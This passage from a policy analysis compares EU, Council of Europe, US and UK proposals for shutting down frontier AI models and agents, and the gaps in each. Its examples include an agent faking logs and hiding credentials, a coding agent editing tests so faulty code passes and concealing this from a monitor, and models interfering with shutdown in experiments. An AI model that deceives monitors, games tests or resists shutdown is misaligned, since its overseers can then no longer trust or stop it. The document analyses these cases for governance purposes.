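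If the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission could ask for mitigation. Trouble at one freight company would hardly meet that test, so the experts would have to show that the same behaviour could cause large-scale damage. Oddly, Article 93 requires such concern for mitigation but not for a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would presumably still expect strong evidence for these more drastic measures.

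If the developer agrees to withdraw the model, it can cut off its EU customers by billing address and location. This is easier than sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic had to try to do in June. The agent in Rotterdam stops because it depends on servers in Singapore. But the model keeps running for customers in other countries, and the withdrawal doesn't prevent one of their agents from breaking into a computer in Europe.

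If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would face a fine of at most €60 million, and one with a turnover below €500 million at most €15 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission could have trouble collecting from a company with no assets in Europe, although most developers would probably comply rather than lose the European market.

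If the model had been open-weight and the freight company was running its own copy, even a willing developer couldn't have stopped the agent.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and some countries outside Europe can also sign it. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the convention's full text.

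Article 16 of the convention requires each member country to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. Each country must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with those values, but is not required to impose one. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) advises countries to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, and to review them so that they can be lifted if the risk falls.

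The explanatory report also comes closer than the treaty to describing controllability. It says that where an AI system makes or substantially informs decisions affecting human rights, human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and responds to its operator. Colgan and colleagues' rogue agent, with its false logs and secret credentials, would meet neither condition. But this passage is commentary on a general article about procedural safeguards, and a country could comply with the treaty without writing these conditions into law.

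The convention has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and countries needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Each country can either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the explanatory report. Norway has chosen to apply the principles directly, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act. A country that only encouraged its AI companies to make safety promises could argue that it was complying.

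The convention's wording on unreleased models, however, is better than the AI Act's. Both exempt research on systems that aren't yet available for use, but the convention's exemption doesn't apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that breaks into a hospital's records during testing would be a fairly clear example of such interference.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on May 15. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Given the ratifications listed in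 October, the earliest possible date was February 1, 2027.

Once in force, the convention would have no inspectors or fines. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, members would report on what they had done. They would settle disputes by negotiation. The convention's text might still have some influence on courts. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article from Cambridge University Press, argues that the convention's principles can guide the development of human-rights standards.

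### Cost and vague wording

Companies have complained about the cost of complying with the AI Act, and the EU has partly agreed. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus amendments as an attempt to simplify the Act and reduce the regulatory burden. The complaint is strongest for high-risk systems, because a small firm selling one screening tool has to meet much the same requirements as a large firm.

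The objection that compliance costs too much is weaker for frontier models. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, renting the chips for a training run at the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations costs roughly $14 million, and leading developers spend far more. A company that can afford this can probably afford evaluations and an incident-reporting team. The Commission argues in its FAQ that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. That argument will get weaker as computing gets cheaper and smaller companies reach the threshold, so the Commission should probably use its power to raise the threshold.

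The objection about vagueness is harder to answer. Article 14 doesn't define a "safe state", and Article 55 uses terms such as "state of the art" and "adequate". A developer can't easily tell in advance whether a model that ignores one stop command in ten thousand complies, and a regulator could find it just as hard to prove that it doesn't.

Part of the reply is that more detail is coming. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines before they had to comply. The code of practice already provides some of this detail for frontier models, and once a harmonised European standard exists, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for deciding how demanding the Act's main requirements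 should be in a given case.

Leaving the tests to a code instead of the Act also makes them easier to update. The EU took 16 extra months to bring in a stop-button rule for systems that mostly do one job, and a test for frontier models set in law in 2024 would have predated the agents that the Commission is now asking about. But a code gives the companies that helped to draft it more say over what they have to prove.

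## Kill-switch bills in the United States

American legislators have drafted much more explicit shutdown rules than the EU's, but none is law. Congress hasn't passed a kill-switch bill, and California's governor vetoed the one that reached him in 2024. Anyone writing an international rule would still probably borrow the drafts' definitions, including some with serious gaps.

### California's SB 1047

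State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed a way to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy and derivative of the model, such as a fine-tuned version, that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to state in advance when it would use the switch, and to consider that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

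Earlier drafts did not limit the duty so clearly to copies under the developer's control. Open-weight developers objected that they couldn't switch off a file on somebody else's computer. *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) describes a backlash in Silicon Valley that June. At that point the bill would also have required companies to guarantee to a new state body that they wouldn't develop models with "a hazardous capability".

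Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty so that it no longer covered downloaded copies of a model. In August 2024, after that change, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if somebody could switch them off. Open-weight developers had a stronger complaint about liability, because the bill would still have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from versions that other people had modified.

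Other amendments that month dropped the new state body and the threat of perjury charges. The bill kept annual third-party audits. It gave no official the power to order a shutdown, although the attorney general could sue. A violation that caused death, injury or property damage could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

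SB 1047 had two useful features that the later federal bill lacks. It covered a model from the start of training, so a developer would have needed a switch for a model it was still testing. It also would have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a covered model, which might have stopped a copy that the developer could not shut down itself.

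Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings, and said smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for covering more models but a weak one for exempting the largest. A general-purpose agent can also enter a high-risk setting even if nobody deployed it there.

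### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, applies two financial tests. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $100 million buys roughly 7 × 10^25 operations, about seven times the EU's threshold. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

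Under the revenue test, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so on a literal reading its developer would have no duty for it until January 2028 at the earliest. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so many models would never be covered while they were the most capable available. A court might avoid this by treating successive versions as one "technology", or the Department of Homeland Security could update the definitions by rule. Counting all of a company's revenue, as California's SB 53 does, would be simpler.

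The cost test could also let models leave the bill's scope without becoming any safer. If cloud prices halved, a system that once needed $150 million of computing power would need $75 million and could no longer be covered.

The bill is not limited to American companies, so it would cover a foreign developer that offered a hosted model and met both tests. The department could investigate abroad where the law allowed, but collecting a fine would be harder.

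### What would justify an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The US House of Representatives text lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
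- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as applying when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm". The bill's text is much broader, because only one of its four definitions requires any harm. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault and the agent instead edits the test so that the faulty program passes, it has arguably met one definition by pursuing a goal that nobody intended. If it also hid the edit from a monitor, it has met a second.

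Developers might have to report thousands of such events, which would be tedious but could be useful, since small deceptions may be early signs of large ones. But the definition is too loose to be grounds for shutting down a model. A shutdown order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a shutdown over one edited test, but the bill sets no standard of proof. A better draft would keep the broad definition for reports and allow a shutdown order only after serious harm or with strong evidence that it was imminent.

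The power is too narrow in another way, because it applies only after an incident has happened. If researchers found that a widely used model could easily be made to attack power stations, the Secretary would have no clear authority to act until the model did something on the list. The bill mentions credible risk only when it describes the graduated controls that the department should consider requiring. Yet Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill in a statement published by Ted Lieu's office for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

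Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the awkward use of export law against Anthropic in June, but it may not have covered either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the breach began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. The agents arguably left the test when they reached another company's systems, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and an unreleased model would still fail the revenue test. In Anthropic's case, the government was worried about what the company's models could do, which isn't a covered incident.

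The reporting deadline is also long for an emergency power. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the department. By then an agent could have finished what it was doing, unless the company had stopped it or somebody else had raised the alarm.

### Appeals, fines and broken switches

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress. Preserving the weights is sensible because investigators need them and the order may be a mistake.

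The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that petitioned at the last moment could therefore wait a week for an answer. In a week offline, a company at the bill's minimum of $500 million in yearly revenue would lose about $10 million, and one earning $50 billion a year from a model would lose nearly $1 billion. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order and doesn't say when an order expires.

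The department could impose fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A model that earns $50 billion a year brings in about $137 million a day, so its owner could pay the maximum fine and still make money by keeping it running. The department would have to hold a hearing before imposing the fine. An injunction would be a more serious threat, and the bill lets the Secretary refer a case to the Attorney General to seek one.

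The bill's main weakness is that it does little to ensure the switch works. It requires companies to maintain the capability but not to test it, and it requires an audit only after an emergency order. It also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this provision could let a developer whose switch failed during an emergency escape a fine by repairing it within that time. If the developer had never tested the switch, the 30 days would not start until the emergency revealed the defect. Requiring an annual test, as the EU's trading rules do, would be an inexpensive improvement, and the department could probably add this requirement through its own rules.

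An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that compulsory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure and that Congress should reject the bill. The security concern has some merit, because a shutdown mechanism is an attractive target for hackers, and hospitals or utilities may come to depend on the model it controls. The bill requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rule on shutdown capabilities, but doesn't repeat this requirement for emergency orders, where it would matter most. But developers of hosted models can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in June, so rejecting the bill wouldn't remove the danger.

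### A switch that only companies control

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

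Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A legislature can mostly address this concern by setting a threshold, as H.R. 9917 does, so that the duty falls on the developer of the underlying model, though the doctor would still lose the software if the developer switched that model off. Paul also made a fair complaint about the procedure, saying that imposing rules on a whole industry in a single day would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

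Leaving the decision to companies prevents a government from abusing the switch, but Vermeer's objection that a company loses money by stopping still applies. Even this milder bill had little support. Kennedy told Fox News that his caucus had "no appetite" for AI regulation. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought an AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections and probably also in the session after them.

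Lieu was more hopeful, saying in November that Congress could pass H.R. 9917 before its term ended in January, although the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee late that month. If it lapses, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and take control of the chamber in January. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. A question about an off switch that mentioned no downside would probably get strong support anywhere, so the figure is weak evidence of how voters would react to losing a service they use.

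### Bans, release controls and audits

Other federal proposals would apply before a model is in use. Senator Bernie Sanders's Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would prohibit systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", according to his office. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was operating.

A ban on the ability to subvert a shutdown is stricter than a requirement to have a kill switch. It could also be very hard to apply, because some language models have already interfered with shutdown in experiments. A regulator would have to decide whether one failure in an artificial test is enough to prove that a model has this ability, or whether the model must subvert a shutdown in ordinary use.

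Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Blocking a release is much less disruptive than a shutdown, since nobody depends on the model yet. But it wouldn't stop an agent from escaping during development.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but it does not list shutdown. California might therefore have been free to create a shutdown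 power but not to require the faster reports that would show when to use it.

On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text had followed by the end of the month. Lieu also rejects a federal ceiling. He has said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", and he asked the industry whether it wanted rules from the federal government or from 50 states.

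### California's order and expert plan

On September 18, 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed an executive order to speed up safety checks and "advance the creation of a 'kill switch'" in frontier AI, a phrase quoted in The Express Tribune's *California moves to create AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order told officials to explore the idea but didn't itself require any company to install a switch. Chen (2026) reports in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* that the order also called for an expert panel to develop new safety measures.

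Newsom published the panel's recommendations on November 18. According to Newsweek, they include baseline safety and security standards, mandatory testing by independent auditors, and state authority to shut down AI agents in an emergency. The plan describes the kill switch as several layers of intervention instead of a single on-off control. The layered design is better because an official who can suspend one account or revoke one agent's credentials has less reason to hesitate than one who can only turn everything off.

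The plan would give companies 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most incidents and keep the existing 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. The shorter deadline is probably the most valuable change for anyone who has to decide on a shutdown, though even 48 hours is long for an agent that can copy itself. Engineers rarely know the cause of an incident while it is happening, so a regulator could ask for a short warning within hours and a full report later.

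A state's power to shut down a model would also be limited. California could readily give orders to a developer headquartered in San Francisco, but the machines running the model might be in Texas. The order would work if the developer were able and willing to stop the model remotely. Otherwise, California would need help from another state or the federal government. The legislature would also have to turn the plan into law, and Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have a large say in its fate.

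### State laws and the White House accord

Existing state laws on frontier AI are mostly about disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the main ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

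SB 53 covers unreleased models better than H.R. 9917. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. But its definition of a reportable incident is narrower, because a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. An agent that broke into a company and took its data might not meet that part of the definition, although deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count separately.

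Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026. An annual audit may miss several generations of models unless it covers how the company tests each new one.

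At the federal level, companies have only made promises. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before those standards are settled.

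The companies could still benefit from starting early, and the standards might eventually require a tested shutdown capability. The obvious weakness is that each company hires its own auditor. Kristian Kersting, an AI professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, raised a similar objection in September to Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators permanently in AI companies. He said that if a few large companies define what is dangerous and choose the inspectors, "that is no longer genuine regulation". A law could let the regulator assign auditors from an approved list and collect their fees from the developers.

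### Who decides, what stops and when

The main proposals give quite different answers to the three questions that Frazier and his co-author Lisa Klaassen raised in Lawfare.

| Proposal | Who decides | What must be stoppable | When a stop is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The developer | Training, and the copies and derivatives the developer controls | Under conditions the developer writes in advance |
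| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | The developer or the Secretary of Homeland Security | The whole system, its users' access or a single account | For an official order, after a covered incident |
| AI Emergency Button Act (blocked in the Senate) | The developer | Advanced models sold in the United States | When a system becomes uncontrollable, in Kennedy's description |
| California's expert plan (recommendations) | The state | AI agents, through several layers of intervention | In an emergency |

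Only H.R. 9917 sets out in detail when a stop is justified, and it gives the Secretary broad discretion. The Secretary must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement, and the president can fire all three at will. A president angry with an AI company could probably justify a stop by pointing to a recent episode in which its model had pursued an unintended goal. The company would then lose its product for days before a court ruled, unless it won an emergency stay.

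Earlier proposals for emergency government control of the internet raised similar worries. Berin Szoka of the think tank TechFreedom argued that tighter definitions would not "prevent abuse without meaningful judicial review", in a comment quoted in TechFreedom's *Internet kill switch bill will return*. H.R. 9917 provides for review, but only if the company requests it, and only once the order is in force. An order could instead lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The government could still act within minutes, but it would have to show its evidence before an innocent company suffered severe damage.

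Having no statute is arguably worse, because the June order against Anthropic showed that the government can already force a worldwide shutdown without one. H.R. 9917 would supply some of the standards and process that Rozenshtein wants, but a government that disliked its requirements could still use export controls unless Congress made the new procedure the only lawful way to order a shutdown.

The bill's power over individual accounts has received less attention. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the model's terms of service, and an emergency order could require them to suspend it. This is the least disruptive way to stop a criminal from misusing a model, but it could also be used to quietly cut off a journalist or a political opponent. The company would have to notify the user where practicable,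 but only the company could appeal, and it has little reason to do so for one customer.

The same is true of customers abroad. If the Secretary shut down a model that a hospital in Kenya relied on, the hospital might receive a notice, but neither it nor its government could ask for a review under the bill.

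## Britain's rejected shutdown power and the Manchester Compact

Britain has many data centres and one of the best-regarded public bodies for testing AI, but American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. In September 2026 the British government rejected a legal power to shut down AI systems inside the country. By the end of November it was asking the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong.

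### The last-resort power

The rejected power began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water and extend them to data centres. The campaign group ControlAI worked on the proposal with the Labour MP Alex Sobel, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored the amendment.

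Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed a clause under which regulations could let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of an important computer system, and that this posed a "catastrophic risk". The clause defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, severe and widespread harm to life, or significant damage to national security.

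This trigger is narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. It would not cover a programming agent that edited a test to hide its failure, but the minister could act before anyone had died.

The clause would have made data-centre operators prepare too. They would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. The American bill, by contrast, doesn't require companies to test their switches. After a shutdown, operators would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. An operator who ignored these duties would have committed an offence. If ministers had then closed the site or turned systems off themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

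The drafting had a serious gap, though. An emergency counted only if the AI system involved was available to "a substantial number of individuals" in Britain or to providers of essential services. The agent in the Brown University example, which a mid-sized firm ran for its own business, would probably not have qualified, even if it had broken into many hospitals. A model still in testing, like those behind the Hugging Face breach, would probably not have qualified either. The clause also provided only that regulations "may" create the power, so a government that disliked the idea could have let the amendment pass and never written the regulations.

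The Commons hadn't considered the clause by early June, and the bill moved to the House of Lords in the summer. There the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power over data centres, which he called a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). He also wanted to give UK AISI legal powers to set standards, inspect and enforce.

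### The Cabinet Office's objection

The Cabinet Office, which leads the government's work on AI safety, rejected the proposed shutdown power on September 11. Officials said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). A spokesperson added that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Parliament could still have adopted the power, but the government's opposition made that unlikely.

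The spokesperson was answering a slightly different proposal, to block access to a model, which would keep British users from reaching it wherever it runs. The last-resort power would shut down machines in Britain, even if the victims were abroad.

| Situation | Would shutting down machines in Britain help? |
|---|---|
| An agent in a British data centre attacks British hospitals | Yes, unless it has already copied itself elsewhere |
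| An agent in a foreign data centre attacks British hospitals | No, the host country would have to act |
| A British water company relies on a foreign developer's model that has become dangerous | Only if the model runs in Britain, though the company could disconnect it |
| An agent in a British data centre attacks French hospitals | Yes, and France would depend on Britain to do it |
| A foreign company develops a dangerous model abroad | No |

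So the Cabinet Office's objection shows that the power would have limited use, but not that it would have none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the objection more bluntly, saying that British people would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligent systems built in the United States. He is probably right that a British switch would be useless against that danger. The clause could still help in smaller emergencies, where a shutdown is also most likely to work.

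An attack in November shows a more practical limit. Attackers using AI tools forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, to take some services offline. The authorities hadn't identified the attackers by November 30, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Ministers would have had nothing to switch off unless they knew which machines the attackers' AI was running on. The attack might not have triggered the power anyway, because the bill doesn't clearly cover government services. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promises only a review of whether it should.

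The objection would apply equally to every other country. If France and Britain each declined to create a shutdown power because an agent might run in the other country, neither could help the other.

Other arguments against the clause are better. Some operators might move their machines to countries without such a rule, and the switch would be a target for hackers, like the one in the American bill. The government could also argue that it was already getting most of the power it needed.

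### Directions to companies and their suppliers

Clause 43 of the same bill would let ministers give directions to regulated companies on national security grounds. In February the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed adding an explicit power to make companies remove, disable or modify hardware and software (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026).

The government later proposed something similar for suppliers. Under its amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), a minister could order an electricity company, for example, to stop using a supplier's service or to disable the supplier's equipment. The minister would have to judge that using the service or equipment could create a national security risk and that the order was necessary and proportionate. The supplier could be anywhere in the world. The amendments don't mention AI models specifically, but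 a hosted model seems to fit "goods, services or facilities" easily.

This is hard to reconcile with the Cabinet Office's objection, because an order to a British electricity company wouldn't prevent anyone from misusing the same model in France either. The government evidently thinks protecting Britain is worthwhile even if the danger continues abroad, at least when the danger comes from a supplier.

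Supplier directions would be slower than a kill switch. Ministers would first have to specify the companies covered, in regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament. In urgent cases they could make the regulations immediately, but these would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved them. Each direction would have to allow a reasonable time for compliance, and ministers would normally consult the company and the supplier beforehand, unless that would harm national security. The procedure is better suited to removing a suspect supplier over several months than to stopping an agent within an hour.

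Sobel's clause would mostly add preparation. A minister might have the authority to order a shutdown under clause 43, but a data-centre operator who had never rehearsed one could take hours to find the right machines. The government could have kept the exercises and the secure communication line while rejecting the new power.

### What the parliamentary committees want

Three days after the rejection, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain.

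The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then looked more closely at frontier models. It began on October 13 by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on November 18.

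The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. A regulator could use such a power earlier than Sobel's, to keep a model from spreading before it damages anything.

The committee also wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of models, including containment that a regulator can enforce. These controls would matter for the models behind this year's breaches, which Sobel's clause would probably have missed. The committee wants stronger safeguards for what it calls "irreversible release", which would include publishing a model's weights.

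The committee praises UK AISI's work but notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when it considers a model less safe than the company does. Access to a model and the power to stop it are therefore each less useful without the other. A minister would have little evidence to justify halting a deployment without access to the model, and testers with full access could only hope that the company listened if they had no such power behind them.

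The committee accepts that most of the leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. It lists international cooperation and a convention on AI safety among five approaches that it thinks may need to be combined. Alongside the report, it asked for evidence on how Britain could help to secure a global convention during its G20 presidency in 2027. A convention would normally be binding, unlike anything Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed so far.

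### The AI Security Institute's letter

Burnham had told reporters in September he wanted to use the G20 presidency to broker a worldwide deal on AI. He said Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

On November 29, UK AISI's two directors gave Burnham a more urgent reason in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their warning that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months".

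Their evidence includes figures from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, reports that an average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic says that AI leads 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Both companies report a very large change within a year, though the figures are their own and "leading" research is a vague term.

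According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. If each set off one alert every hundred days, staff would receive 300 alerts a day, or about one every five minutes. Under a rule like OpenAI's, they would have half an hour to decide whether each one was a false alarm. Enough staff might manage this, but not if the number of agents grew tenfold and the number of reviewers didn't.

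The directors also wrote that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). This creates a problem for the agreement Burnham announced the next day.

### The four guardrails

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for the compact. For each guardrail, the table gives the largest missing detail and the nearest existing or proposed rule.

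| Guardrail | What Britain hasn't yet specified | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in | Who steps in, how fast, and which models must allow it | The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending US bill |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, and the deadline | New York's RAISE Act, with a 72-hour deadline from January 2027 |
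| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Who chooses the experts and what they may see | The European Commission's powers to evaluate models, in force |
| AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Which uses are unacceptable, and whether developers may publish weights | The EU's AI Act, which bans some uses but allows open weights |

The first guardrail is the most important for controllability and the hardest to turn into a rule. If nobody knows how to ensure that a model does what its developers intend, a strict rule would keep every frontier model off the market. A rule that developers could meet would have to focus on detecting failures and intervening. It would need a maximum failure rate for controllability tests and a deadline for stopping a model, but the announcement includes neither.

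"Step in" could also mean a shutdown capability for developers or a shutdown power for governments. The Cabinet Office had rejected the government power eleven weeks earlier. The domestic measures Burnham announced with the compact include a Cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protecting public services, but not a power to stop a model.

UK AISI has promised to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. That gave it about two weeks, which is realistic only if much of the work already existed, perhaps in the best-practice paper it published in October. Burnham is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation, though a company could presumably still refuse one.

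The Manchester Compact's legal form is also unclear. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, which don't bind their countries in law. In 2019 they endorsed AI principles based on those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD revised its principles in 2024 to add that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesirable ways. The Compact would add little if it merely repeated this in stronger language. An agreed deadline for reporting incidents would be more useful.

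The leaders aren't due to sign the compact until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long. At the current pace, developers will have released several more generations of frontier models by then.

### What became of the Bletchley and Seoul promises

Britain has tried voluntary agreements before. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

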